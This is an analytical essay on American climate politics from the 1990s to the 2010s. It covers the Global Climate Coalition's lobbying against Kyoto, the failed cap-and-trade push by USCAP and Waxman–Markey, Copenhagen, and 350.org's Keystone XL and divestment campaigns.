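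The coalition's recorded spending between 1994 and 2001 was a modest $8.3 million, all from membership dues. This small budget was effective because the coalition repeated the same three arguments for a decade: that the science was uncertain, that limits would damage the economy, and that developing countries had to take part. It made these arguments to Congress 18 times, and also at the treaty talks and in the press. From 1993 it employed the public relations firm of E. Bruce Harrison, who had organised the chemical industry's attack on Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring*. The firm recruited outside experts to back the coalition's claims and planned to enlist business leaders in the districts of key members of Congress. ClimateFiles, an archive of industry documents, holds a November 1997 memo about coordinating local spokespeople against Kyoto. It describes the effort as astroturf, meaning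 a campaign made to look as if it came from ordinary citizens.

Economic studies were probably the coalition's most effective tool. A study it commissioned in 1998 put the direct cost of Kyoto at $2,700 for a family of four. Critics used another coalition-sponsored study to warn of losses of up to $120 billion, while the White House expected $7 billion to $12 billion. An economist who worked on several of the coalition's studies later said that they had deliberately not examined in full what climate change itself would cost. The studies therefore showed voters what Kyoto would cost but not the full value of the damage it could help prevent.

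### The dispute over Chapter 8

By December 1995, the coalition knew that its weakest argument was the one about science. That month, its own scientists wrote in an internal memo that virtually all the contrarians' scientific claims were false. The IPCC released the report with the "discernible" sentence the same month. The evidence for that sentence was in Chapter 8, whose lead author was Ben Santer, an American climate scientist.

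The delegates in Madrid had accepted the long chapters and approved the short summary. Global Climate Coalition (1996) explained this distinction in a paper on the affair. Santer had edited the chapter after the meeting. In May 1996 a trade newspaper, *Energy Daily*, reported the coalition's charge that someone had rewritten the document without proper authority. Santer (1996) replied by email on 3 June that he had hoped any dispute would "focus on the science itself, and not on the scientists". Later that month Frederick Seitz, a physicist and well-known sceptic, took the accusation to the *Wall Street Journal*. Edwards and Schneider recount in *The 1995 IPCC Report* that Seitz quoted several deleted sentences expressing doubt and alleged a "corruption of the peer-review process".

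Authors were supposed to revise their chapters in response to comments, and AIP's history concludes that Santer was following the rules. Bolin defended him publicly, and most delegates to the treaty talks thought the charges baseless. But *Hot Politics*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, cites a State Department memo that advised chapter authors to modify their text, and an editorial in the journal *Nature* in which IPCC officials explained that the chapter had to conform to the summary. Readers may well suspect that politicians wrote the science if governments negotiate a summary and scientists then change the underlying chapter to match.

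In this case, though, governments had weakened the original draft of the summary. The IPCC responded to the affair by adding review editors, who check how authors deal with comments.

One IPCC official called the attack "totally ineffective", and it did fail to change the negotiators' minds. It also led some members to leave the coalition. The oil company BP left in October 1996, and its chief executive said the following year that industry should prepare for global warming. Most of the big oil and car companies later left too, under pressure from shareholders and an environmental campaign.

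### Byrd–Hagel and the American withdrawal

The other two arguments worked much better. In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It opposed any agreement that left out cuts by developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The coalition had helped the two senators gather support, and its chief executive, William O'Keefe, said it had been meeting members of Congress every week. That autumn a sister organisation launched a $13 million publicity campaign with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work."

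Brulle concludes that the lobbying contributed to the vote. This is likely, but the size of the vote is a reason to doubt that the lobbying was decisive. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 opponents can block one. Even if the coalition had won over 50 of the 95 senators, the other 45 would have been enough to block the treaty. But a vote for the resolution was not quite a vote against Kyoto, since a senator who wanted a treaty could still want it to include China. Most claims about the coalition's influence come from people with a reason to exaggerate it, including O'Keefe and the public relations firm that billed for the work.

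When the coalition tried to raise money for another campaign after Kyoto, an official recalled, "the appetite just wasn't there for it", because its member companies expected the resolution and the Republican majority in the Senate to stop the treaty anyway. President Clinton's negotiators signed the protocol but could not persuade developing countries to accept emissions limits at the next conference, and Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate.

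The parties' leaders were moving apart by then. In 1992 a Republican president had signed the climate treaty and the Senate had approved it without a recorded vote. After Kyoto, the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, said that the Senate would not ratify a "flawed" agreement, while Gore was publicly identified with it. George W. Bush still promised action on global warming in his 2000 campaign, but in March 2001, as president, he renounced the protocol and rejected any regulation of carbon dioxide. His administration also insisted on replacing the IPCC's chair, Robert Watson, whom it suspected of environmentalist bias. The talking points for a White House meeting with the coalition's members that June included the statement that Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you".

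By 2001, one party's administration had signed Kyoto and the other's had rejected it. But no senator from either party had voted against Byrd–Hagel, so the two parties' senators were still much closer to each other than Gore and Bush were. The gap between the parties opened years before the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, took up the issue.

### Expert diplomacy or the cost of limits?

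There is some truth in the view that climate advocates provoked this opposition by letting scientists and diplomats settle the matter without the people who would have to pay. Industry formed the coalition before any climate treaty existed, partly in response to James Hansen's testimony, which it considered "very alarmist". And because the case for action rested so heavily on an expert report, discrediting the people who wrote it was an obvious tactic.

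The cost of limits, however, explains the coalition's behaviour much better. In 1992 it urged the Senate to approve the climate treaty, which was as much the work of experts and diplomats as Kyoto was but contained no binding cuts. When the Berlin Mandate promised binding cuts, the coalition regarded it as a disaster. It had also fought limits that involved no diplomacy: bills in Congress in 1989 and 1990, and possible mandatory measures in Clinton's 1993 domestic plan. Cost also explains its interest in Hansen's testimony. The chemical industry had just had to accept mandatory cuts in gases that damage the ozone layer, and other companies could see that a scientific warning might lead to limits on them too.

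A costly limit would not necessarily have provoked a successful revolt, though. European governments ratified Kyoto and built a carbon market to enforce its limits. American opponents had some advantages, above all the requirement that two-thirds of the Senate approve a treaty. They also had a good argument that Kyoto was unfair because it set no emissions limit for China. This argument won over senators who were not simply defending coal.

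A different agreement might therefore have faced narrower opposition in Washington, but negotiators probably could not have got one. The coalition had demanded cuts by developing countries as early as the 1992 Rio conference. Brulle believes it did so because it knew those countries would refuse.

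## 2006–2010: Insider bargaining fails in Washington and Copenhagen

After the fight over Kyoto, several large American environmental groups decided to reach a deal with business before returning to Congress. In January 2007, they and a group of chief executives announced the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to design and lobby for a law limiting the country's emissions. The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol reports in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that each member paid $100,000 a year and had its chief executive take part in the negotiations.

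The plan followed from the way the Senate votes. A minority of senators can block a bill by filibuster, refusing to let debate end, unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it. Some Democrats from coal and oil states were certain to oppose any limit on carbon, so a bill needed Republican votes, and USCAP's members assumed that Republicans would follow business. They had a precedent in the trading system for acid rain, which Fred Krupp, the president of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), had worked on with an electricity executive and George H. W. Bush's White House. Congress passed it by a wide margin in 1990, and it reduced the pollution at a lower cost than expected. Similar bills for carbon won 43 votes in the Senate in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008.

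### A law negotiated in advance

Five days before Barack Obama took office, more than two dozen companies and five environmental groups proposed a cap-and-trade system in USCAP's *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* (2009). The government would cap the country's total emissions, and companies would trade allowances much as countries did under Kyoto. The members wanted to cut emissions to 14–20% below their 2005 level by 2020 and to 80% below it by 2050. They left a range for 2020 so that each member could keep lobbying for its preferred figure.

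Much of the bargaining was about who would get allowances free. Suppose a coal-burning utility emits 10 million tonnes a year and allowances cost $15 a tonne. The utility pays $150 million if it has to buy them all, but only $30 million if the government gives it 8 million. The national cap is the same either way, so negotiators could win over a company without letting total emissions rise, though the public lost the revenue from selling those allowances. Offsets, which are credits for reducing emissions or absorbing carbon outside the cap, such as by planting trees on farmland, were a riskier concession because they had the same weakness as Kyoto's project credits. USCAP's members said their targets were affordable only with large quantities of offsets.

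Some environmentalists attacked the plan on the day it appeared. Handley (2009), in *USCAP Blueprint Chorus Sings Complex Tune to Half-Empty Caucus Room*, collected some of their responses, including a Greenpeace blog post titled "CEOs Guilty of Crimes Against Humanity Seek A Plea Bargain".

Skocpol's more useful criticism is about bargaining power. A company could help write the blueprint and also belong to a trade association that lobbied against the resulting bill. The environmental groups could not hedge this way, because the partnership would have collapsed if they had campaigned for something tougher. They also needed a law more than the companies did, so they kept making concessions.

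### From the House to the Senate

On 26 June 2009, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 to pass a bill along these lines, known as Waxman–Markey after its Democratic sponsors, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. It would have cut emissions to 17% below the 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050, and it was the first economy-wide cap to pass either chamber, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*.

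According to ProPublica's *House Vote 477*, 211 Democrats and 8 Republicans voted for the bill, and 44 Democrats and 168 Republicans voted against. USCAP's defenders can point to the eight Republicans, since the bill would have lost by nine votes if they had opposed it. Its critics can reply that fewer than one Republican in twenty supported the bill after two years of work by some of the country's largest companies.

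The opposition grew that summer. Conservative activists, many of them from the new Tea Party movement, filled the public meetings that members of Congress held in August and denounced Waxman–Markey and Obama's health reform. Advertisements called the bill "cap and tax" and warned that it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated $80 to $111 per household, according to EESI (2009), an energy policy institute. Few voters could judge between the two figures. In a poll that May, only 24% had said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

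In the Senate, John Kerry, a Democrat, Joseph Lieberman, an independent, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, had to find 60 votes. The journalist Ryan Lizza reconstructed their talks in an article for the *New Yorker*. In *New Yorker & Green Wire*, Proegler (2010) forwarded the article to colleagues at BP, one of the companies the senators had bargained with. The three senators first asked individual Republicans what they wanted. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska wanted drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge, which Democrats had spent decades protecting. Olympia Snowe of Maine made a new request at every meeting and never committed herself.

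Early in 2010 the three senators turned to the lobbies behind the Republicans instead. They let the US Chamber of Commerce write the clause that would stop the Environmental Protection Agency from regulating carbon under existing law. They offered Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips a special arrangement for petrol in return for about six weeks without attacks from the oil industry's main association. The big electric utilities asked for another billion dollars' worth of free allowances and a three-year delay, and the senators agreed to nearly all of it within minutes, though their own staff protested.

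These deals produced promises of support, or at least of silence, from industry, but they did not produce Republican votes. On 20 April 2010 Kerry told the White House he had five Republicans, including Graham. The Democrats and their allies had 59 seats, so even with all five the bill could have survived only four defections. One of the five, George LeMieux of Florida, had already told the senators that he could not support the bill in public.

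Graham withdrew four days later. Someone in the administration had falsely told Fox News that he wanted a higher petrol tax. Harry Reid, the Senate's Democratic leader, had announced that immigration would come before the climate bill, and he would not give Graham political cover on the oil deal. BP's Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded hours after Kerry's meeting, so the remaining sponsors had a bill that expanded offshore drilling while oil spread across the Gulf of Mexico. They cut it back to cover only electric utilities and even offered those a weaker target. In July, Reid abandoned the bill without holding a vote.

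### Skocpol's explanation

Skocpol's report, commissioned by the Rockefeller Family Fund, begins by comparing the failed climate bill with the health reform that Democrats passed in the same two years, under the same president and Congress and in the same recession. The health reform was just as complicated and about as unpopular. She attributes part of the difference in outcome to a coalition called Health Care for America Now, which had $47 million over two years. Its unions and community groups organised across the country from 2008, well before there was a bill, and agreed on a shared list of demands, including a public insurance plan. When the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat in Massachusetts in January 2010 and many Democrats wavered, the coalition dropped that demand but kept pressing members of Congress in their own districts to pass the rest.

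Climate advocates had more money. A group of foundations had committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to climate work, though only part for American legislation. Most of the political effort went into USCAP, lobbying and advertising. A field campaign, Clean Energy Works, put about 200 organisers into 28 states, but it started only after the House vote. Its slogan was "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". In Skocpol's view, the climate campaign left the details to insiders and asked the public only for general approval, so nobody outside Washington had much reason to fight for the bill when it got into trouble.

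She then turns to the Republicans, using the League of Conservation Voters' scores, which measure how often each legislator votes the way environmentalists want. The gap between the parties in Congress grew from 29 points out of 100 in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. Republican voters moved much less, so she looks for the cause among donors, think tanks and conservative media. In February 2007, when the IPCC published a new report and Al Gore's film about global warming won two Oscars, Fox News switched within hours from describing the IPCC's findings to presenting them as a hoax. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about warming had risen from 26% in 2004 to 41% in March 2007. Soon afterwards concern began to fall, and doubts grew fastest among Republicans.

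On her account, the Tea Party completed the change. It began in February 2009 with anger over help for people who could not pay their mortgages, and grew to about 900 local groups, backed by wealthy donors and national organisations. Its supporters voted in Republican primaries, where a small, determined group can end a politician's career. Chief executives could offer a senator donations and public support, but could not protect him from these voters.

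Graham's experience fits this well. The day after he and Kerry announced their partnership in October 2009, people at a meeting in his home state called him a traitor. The timing fits less well in other cases. John McCain, who had sponsored the earlier carbon bills, was already retreating from a new one in February 2009, when the Tea Party was only days old. He did so because a conservative radio host was thinking of running against him. Mike Castle, one of the eight House Republicans who had voted for Waxman–Markey, lost his primary in September 2010, two months after the Senate bill died. His defeat helps explain why Republicans avoided the subject afterwards, but not why the bill died. The long drift that Skocpol measures with the scores therefore seems to matter more than the Tea Party.

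She ends by claiming that the attempt to pass the bill strengthened its opponents. The bill gave conservative groups a target to organise against, and the House elected in November 2010 tried to strip the Environmental Protection Agency of its power to regulate greenhouse gases. Fred Upton, a Republican who had called climate change a serious problem, retracted this to stay in line for the chairmanship of the energy committee.

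This is the hardest part of Skocpol's case to establish. The Tea Party also had health reform, the stimulus and Obama to oppose, and would surely have existed without a climate bill. She also accepts that the weak economy and low turnout hurt the Democrats in 2010, and that few voters had the environment in mind. The bill probably helped to make opposition to climate policy a test of loyalty for Republicans, but nobody has shown how much weaker that opposition would have been without the bill.

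### Was it a near miss?

Eric Pooley, a journalist who had written a book on the campaign and then joined EDF, replied in Grist, an environmental magazine. He argued that USCAP was one part of a plan that always included outside pressure, and that Skocpol was blaming the part that had worked best, since it had ended big business's veto over climate bills and won the House vote. He said the outside part failed because there was no time. Democrats controlled Congress and the White House, and both presidential candidates had supported a cap, but such moments are short and a grassroots movement takes years to build.

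Pooley was right about how short the moment would be. But Health Care for America Now got its first large grant early in 2008, when climate foundations also had plenty to spend, so climate advocates could have built a campaign too. Mike Tidwell, who ran a grassroots climate group in Maryland and Virginia, wrote in Grist that several national funding programmes whose stated purpose was to build support outside Washington had explicitly excluded state groups like his. Pooley also argued that groups with large memberships stayed out because the bill did not excite them. That rather supports Skocpol, since USCAP's members had decided what kind of bill to propose.

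David Roberts, who covered the bill for Grist, agreed with her about the Republicans and about the weakness of advocates who relied on opinion polls. But he thought that if there had been no filibuster, or the recession had come at another time, the bill would have passed and everyone would be praising USCAP for being clever. This is a good reason not to judge a strategy only by its result. But luck also helped the bill in the House. If four of its supporters there had voted against it, it would have failed, and few people would now credit USCAP with anything.

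Skocpol replied in Grist that Democrats had helped keep climate legislation subject to the filibuster. The Senate can pass some budget measures with 51 votes, and Democrats used that route to finish health reform. In April 2009, more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted with Republicans to rule it out for climate legislation. Many of them, she argued, did not want to face a climate vote that could pass. Avoiding the filibuster would therefore have required different Democratic senators as well as different rules. She blamed USCAP's defeat on a bad strategy, while Pooley blamed poor execution.

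Her answer shows that the bill was more than one lucky break from passing, but it also exposes a weakness in her comparison with health reform. Health reform could pass with Democratic votes alone, and its grassroots coalition only had to hold Democrats to something their party had wanted for decades. Climate campaigners would have had to change the minds of senators like Evan Bayh, a Democrat from Indiana, which got 94% of its electricity from coal. When Lieberman came to lobby him, Bayh kept holding up a map of coal use. Local organising might have persuaded a few such senators, but opponents could also have organised plenty of coal workers and worried ratepayers.

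Health reform also relied more on insider bargaining than the comparison suggests. The White House made deals with drug companies and hospitals, and Washington Monthly puts the drug industry's advertising in favour of the law at $150 million. Skocpol concedes that most Washington insiders she and a colleague interviewed dismissed the coalition's contribution. One success and one failure are too few cases to show how much the organising added.

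The recession made higher energy prices harder to defend, and Gore was among those who blamed it for the bill's failure. But it did not stop the House from passing the bill or Congress from passing health reform. Public concern about warming had started to fall in 2007, before the downturn. Skocpol cites research that found the economy had only a modest effect on that concern, and what politicians said about the issue had the largest.

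Many environmentalists blamed Obama for letting climate slip behind health reform and then financial reform. Lizza reports that in early 2010 the White House announced $54.5 billion in nuclear loan guarantees and a large expansion of offshore drilling, the two things Graham had planned to offer Republicans in exchange for their votes. It asked for nothing in return and did not tell the senators about the drilling beforehand. But the White House had worked hard for votes in the House, and an aide to Markey said the bill would have failed there without it. When campaigners asked for more help in the Senate, Obama's chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them "to get me some Republicans".

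A commentator in Legal Planet's *The New Yorker on Climate Legislation* (2010) read Lizza's article as proof that only a miracle could have got the bill through the Senate. That seems closer to the truth than the claim that Obama wasted the chance to pass it. Graham might have stayed if the White House had been more careful, but he was one senator, and none of the other four on Kerry's list had promised a vote. USCAP's plan was designed to bring in Republicans, and it failed to do so. The alternative, a large grassroots campaign, would also have had to win over coal-state Democrats, and might well have failed.

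### Copenhagen

The partnership's members had hoped for an American law in time for the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, calling it "an essential precondition" for a full international agreement. Kyoto's targets ran only until the end of 2012 and did not bind the United States or China, by then the two largest emitters. At a 2007 conference in Bali, governments had given themselves two years to agree on what would follow. Most advocates wanted a binding treaty that covered every large economy.

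By mid-November 2009, Obama and other leaders had accepted that they would not get a binding climate treaty that year. More than 100 heads of state and government came to Copenhagen anyway. Negotiators from nearly 200 countries spent two weeks failing to agree on long draft texts. On the last day, Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main points of a shorter one, the Copenhagen Accord. Because UN climate conferences decide by consensus, a handful of objectors, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, could prevent its adoption, and the conference only "took note" of it.

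The accord recognised the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C, and promised a review by 2015 that would consider 1.5°C. Each country would submit its own target or plan for 2020 by the end of January, rather than being assigned a share of the necessary cuts. Rich countries promised close to $30 billion for poorer ones over the next three years, and set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020 from public and private sources. Developing countries agreed to report on their actions and let others examine the reports, as the Americans had insisted. None of this was legally binding, and the pledged cuts added up to much less than the 2°C limit required. Governments formally adopted most of the accord's contents a year later, in Cancún.

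The United States pledged to cut emissions by about 17% from 2005 levels, the figure in Waxman–Markey, but the pledge depended on Congress passing a law. When the Senate bill failed seven months later, the country had a target but no legislation to meet it. China offered to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45%, so its total emissions could keep rising as its economy grew.

This changed what advocates who had spent years on the treaty talks could expect a summit to achieve. The Kyoto approach was to agree on a limit internationally and then press governments to carry it out at home. At Copenhagen, leaders brought whatever domestic politics already allowed and wrote it into an appendix. Better evidence would hardly have helped, since the IPCC had called the warming "unequivocal" two years earlier and the leaders accepted its findings in the accord itself. By 2009 the large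 emitters thought they knew their interests, which left little room for the kind of influence Haas had described.

Campaigners also lost their access in the final and most important days of the Copenhagen conference. Tens of thousands of people had registered, and the organisers shut out most observers from non-governmental groups, saying the building was too full. Lobbyists who had followed the negotiations for a decade watched the end on television. Many groups kept attending the yearly conferences, but a growing number concluded that they had to change what governments wanted before the delegates left home.

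### How far the failures caused the turn to mass organising

The turn to mass organising began before the two failures, so they cannot have started it. The campaign group 350.org held a worldwide day of action in October 2009, and the large march in Copenhagen took place six days before the accord. The Sierra Club, one of the oldest American environmental groups, appointed a more confrontational director in March 2010, while the Senate talks were still going on.

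The failures weakened the case for waiting. Until 2010, a campaigner who wanted to block a coal plant or hold a street protest had to answer colleagues who said a national law was close and a fight with energy companies might wreck it. In the last months of the Senate talks, groups to the left of USCAP were already angry that the senators would give up the Environmental Protection Agency's power over carbon. After July there was no bill left to protect, and the November elections left no prospect of another for years, which would have pushed advocates towards other methods whatever they thought of USCAP. By 2013 even Pooley was praising 350.org and saying the movement needed "an outside game and an inside game". Tidwell wished 350.org had been as large in 2009 as it had since become.

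Skocpol had not recommended protest. She doubted that "occasional demonstrations of tens of thousands of avowed environmentalists" would move Congress. She wanted lasting alliances with unions, churches and health workers, and a simpler law that would charge for carbon and send most of the money back to every citizen as a yearly cheque. Tidwell had tried a similar idea on audiences in church basements from autumn 2008, and found that people who could not follow cap and trade liked it at once. A Maryland congressman introduced it as a bill on 1 April 2009, a day after Waxman–Markey appeared, which annoyed several national environmental groups.

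## 2007–2015: 350.org, Keystone XL, divestment and the Paris Agreement

While the large environmental groups were bargaining with companies over a climate bill, the writer Bill McKibben and a few recent graduates of Middlebury College in Vermont, including May Boeve, were organising rallies. In January 2007, they opened a website called Step It Up and asked people to demonstrate on 14 April for an 80% cut in American carbon emissions by 2050. They hoped for 100 rallies and got more than 1,400, according to Schlickeisen's *Step It Up campaign leads national demonstration*.

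McKibben says in *350* that it worked, and his evidence is that Barack Obama's and Hillary Clinton's presidential campaigns both adopted the 80% goal within a week. But a Senate bill introduced that January already contained an 80% target, so the candidates could have got the goal from the bill.

Dana Fisher, the sociologist who later drafted the IPCC's passage on protest, surveyed people at ten events during a second, smaller round of rallies that November. The largest drew about 250 people. She reports in *Who Are Climate Change Activists in America?* that 95% placed themselves left of centre and 89% had contacted an elected official in the past year, compared with about a third of Americans. About 38% had heard of the day mainly through the internet, compared with under 5% at a big demonstration against the Republicans in 2004. The website was evidently a quick way to find people who were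 already active, but it brought in few others.

### How 350 became a slogan

In December 2007 James Hansen told a scientific meeting that the safe limit for carbon dioxide in the air was no more than 350 parts per million, when the level was already 383. McKibben publicised the figure in the *Washington Post* that month, as EcoEquity's *Remember This* (2007) records, and in 2008 the Step It Up group took the name 350.org from it.

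Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2008), in *Target Atmospheric CO2*, based the limit on the Earth's past. At the height of the last ice age, the planet was about 5°C colder than in the warm period that followed. It retained about 6.5 watts per square metre less energy, because the air held less greenhouse gas and larger ice sheets reflected more sunlight. The temperature therefore changed by about three quarters of a degree per watt. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts, so it should warm the planet by about 3°C, which matches climate models. But this calculation treats the ice sheets as fixed, when over centuries they melt and expose darker ground that absorbs more heat. Counting the ice as part of the response doubles the estimate to 6°C.

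The researchers also found that the planet had been nearly ice-free until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 parts per million, with an uncertainty range of 350 to 550. They concluded that the level had to come down to 350 at most, "but likely less than that".

Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist who worked with Hansen, thought that any exact target was "an inexact science at best", but that the case against adding more carbon dioxide was very strong. In *350*, Schmidt (2009) compared people quarrelling over the number to travellers who want to reach California but have set off towards Maine, and are arguing about where to park in Los Angeles. Grist's *Parting company with McKibben and maybe Hansen* objected on more practical grounds that the goal would mean replacing the world's entire energy infrastructure.

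The demand for 350 still came from a scientist, but McKibben wanted the number because people can read it in almost any country. He saw no way to lobby 180 governments, but thought negotiators would feel some pressure if people everywhere came to associate 350 with safety.

Seven staff members each took a region of the world, with small salaries and travel money from the Rockefeller and Schumann foundations, according to a passage from McKibben's memoir in *350.org origin* (2017). They looked for people already leading local groups. HuffPost's *350 Global Day of Action* says the staff sent these volunteers a nine-step planning guide, ran training sessions, worked in more than 17 languages and answered every email individually. The volunteers decided what to do, and McKibben compared the result to a potluck supper.

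On 24 October 2009, 350.org's organisers held 5,245 events in 181 countries. Democracy Now!'s *International Day of Climate Action Marked in 181 Nations* (2009) reported that around the Dead Sea, Israelis formed a giant 3, Palestinians a 5 and Jordanians a 0. Some organisers in Africa and Asia slipped into five-star hotels to use the wifi and send photographs to New York, where staff passed them to newsrooms. This method did not need large crowds, since thirty people with a camera counted as one event, as did 15,000 schoolchildren in Addis Ababa. At Copenhagen that December, more than 100 countries, most of them poor, endorsed the 350 target, but none of the largest emitters did.

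### Keystone XL

After the Senate climate bill failed in 2010, 350.org needed to target a decision that one person could make. It chose Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline to carry up to 830,000 barrels of oil a day from Alberta's oil sands towards refineries on the Gulf of Mexico. Producing oil from these sands takes more energy than most drilling. Because the pipeline would cross the border, it needed a presidential permit, so Obama could stop it without a vote in Congress. Boeve also mentions the timing, a year before the election, and the Indigenous groups, farmers and ranchers who were already fighting the pipeline. *Strategic Gestures in Bill McKibben's Climate Change Rhetoric* describes this strategy as applying leverage to a local decision in the hope of wider effects.

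From 20 August to 3 September 2011, protesters held daily sit-ins outside the White House against the Keystone XL pipeline. *White House Sit-Ins End, but Keystone XL Fight Isn't Over* (Nunez, 2011) reported that police arrested 1,252 of them, by the organisers' count. In early November a larger crowd encircled the building. Four days later the State Department postponed its decision on the pipeline so that it could study another route through Nebraska.

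There is some evidence that the pipeline would have been approved without the protests. In October 2010, before they began, Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, said the department was "inclined" to approve it. But Nebraska's Republican governor also opposed the route because it crossed an important aquifer, which gave Obama a politically safe reason to delay. In January 2012, after Congress had set a deadline, Obama rejected the application but let the company reapply. He supported the pipeline's southern section, which opened in 2014.

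Obama issued the final refusal in November 2015. In The White House's *Statement by the President on the Keystone XL Pipeline* (2015), he said that the pipeline would do little for jobs, petrol prices or energy security, and that approving it would have undercut American leadership on climate. He also called its role in politics "overinflated" and denied that it was "the express lane to climate disaster". The price of petrol had fallen by $1.27 a gallon in three years, which made refusal easier. The campaign's clearest effect was on the Democratic Party. Clinton, by then running for president, had come out against the pipeline that September.

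It also gave Republicans a cause. They passed a bill to approve the pipeline, but Obama vetoed it. Polls generally found that more Americans supported the pipeline than opposed it. Donald Trump moved to revive the project four days after taking office in 2017 and signed a permit that March. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Keystone XL Pipeline* lists what followed. A federal court in Montana blocked construction in 2018 after finding the environmental review inadequate. Trump issued a new permit in 2019 and building began in April 2020, but within days the same court threw out a permit the company needed for river crossings. Joe Biden revoked the presidential permit on his first day in office, and the company abandoned the project in June 2021.

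The Keystone campaign's effect on the climate depends on what would have happened to the oil without the pipeline. The State Department expected producers to send it by rail and extract about as much either way, so it estimated that the pipeline would add 1 to 27 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Erickson and Lazarus (2014), in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets*, estimated anywhere from almost nothing to 110 million tonnes. In their model, extra supply lowers the world price slightly, and consumption rises by 0.6 barrels for every barrel added. If the pipeline led producers to extract another 830,000 barrels a day, or about 300 million a year, the world would burn about 180 million more barrels a year. If trains would have carried all of that oil anyway, the effect would be close to zero.

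The energy analyst Michael Levi objected that the model was too simple and depended heavily on the assumed oil price. In *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either*, Lazarus and Erickson (2014) conceded that at $65 to $75 a barrel the pipeline would add at most 54 million tonnes of emissions, because other producers would cut back more. But at those prices the State Department itself expected the pipeline to raise production substantially. The highest estimate, 110 million tonnes, was only about 0.3% of the world's fossil emissions.

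The Canadian writer Naomi Klein warned outside the White House in 2011 that if Keystone XL failed, "they're going to build another one in my country across the Rockies", according to Waging Nonviolence's *Entirely surrounded* (2011). Canada opened an expanded pipeline to the Pacific in 2024, and tankers now take some of its oil to China. In April 2026 Trump signed a permit for a new line from the Canadian border to Wyoming, which Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Permit for Oil Pipeline Echoing Keystone XL* (2026) calls a "quasi-revival". In June the Canadian company South Bow said that it and Bridger, the line's American developer, plan a second pipeline, from Wyoming to Oklahoma, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada’s South Bow to develop new Wyoming-Oklahoma pipeline project* (2026). So the campaign stopped Keystone XL for at least a decade, at considerable cost to its owner, but probably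 kept much less oil in the ground than the pipeline would have carried.

### McKibben's arithmetic

In July 2012 McKibben published an article in *Rolling Stone* called "Global Warming's Terrifying New Math". The Center for Global Development's *Terrifying New Math and Old Politics* (2012) summarises its three numbers. Governments had agreed at Copenhagen that warming should stay below 2°C. For what McKibben considered a reasonable chance of that, four in five, people could emit another 565 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. The coal, oil and gas in proven reserves would release 2,795 billion tonnes if burned.

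The reserves were therefore about five times the allowance, so four fifths of them would have to stay in the ground. At the 2011 rate of emissions, the allowance would last about 18 years. McKibben valued the fuel that companies and governments would have to abandon at about $20 trillion, and concluded that the fossil fuel industry would never accept the loss voluntarily. He called the industry "Public Enemy Number One", and 350.org asked universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies, as many had done with companies in apartheid South Africa.

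The arithmetic was sound, but on its own it did not establish divestment as the remedy. The figures came from Carbon Tracker, a group of financial analysts in London, which attributed only 745 billion tonnes of the reserves to the largest publicly listed companies. Governments and state companies held most of the rest. Universities owned no shares in the Saudi state oil company, for example, so they could not divest from it.

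Selling shares also takes no money from the company. If a university sells $10 million of oil shares, another investor buys them, and the company has the same wells and cash as before. The price falls only if so many owners sell that the remaining buyers demand a discount, and the lower price for the same dividend soon attracts investors who do not object to oil. The campaign could hurt companies more by making it costly for them to raise new money, or by persuading politicians to act against them.

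### What divestment changed

By September 2017, 749 institutions with $5.53 trillion in investments had joined the divestment campaign, according to *The McKibben effect* (Roberts, 2017). The $5.53 trillion includes all the institutions' investments, most of which were never in fossil fuels. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, two business scholars who studied the campaign, acknowledge in The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* that it had little effect on share prices.

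The divestment campaign may have had a slower effect on finance. In *Voice Through Divestment*, Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo used Twitter data to track the spread of the divestment idea. They found that it peaked before the wave of net-zero commitments, while the "carbon premium" (the extra return investors want for holding high-emission companies) was rising. They argue that cautious investors took the campaign as a sign of tougher regulation to come. But governments were also tightening climate policy in those years, which would have worried such investors anyway.

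Schifeling and Hoffman looked for an effect on public debate. The University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* reports that they collected about 42,000 articles on climate change, published by 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015, and used software to map how topics were connected. A topic scores highly on such a map if it is linked to other well-connected topics. A carbon tax that comes up only in articles about Australia, for instance, stays at the edge, but moves towards the centre if it starts to appear alongside Congress, hurricanes and oil companies.

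The researchers first tracked mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment, then checked whether the idea of divestment spread into articles that did not involve the campaigners, and finally looked at what happened to the other topics. Until mid-2012, liberal and conservative topics had similar, moderate scores, while McKibben's demands were at the edge. By 2013, both his demands and the liberal topics had risen sharply. Over the whole period, the scores of liberal topics rose by 97% on average, and the carbon tax's score rose by 134%. The researchers see this as a positive radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand made the moderate ones look reasonable. They suggest that Klein's 2014 book attacking capitalism had much less influence because investors could translate divestment into talk of "stranded assets" but had no equivalent for her argument.

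The rise is well documented, but its cause is harder to establish because the study had no comparison without the campaign. Other events in 2012 and 2013 could also have contributed. Two of the topics that rose were severe weather and "carbon pollution". Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in October 2012, and the White House used the phrase "carbon pollution" to promote its new rules for power plants.

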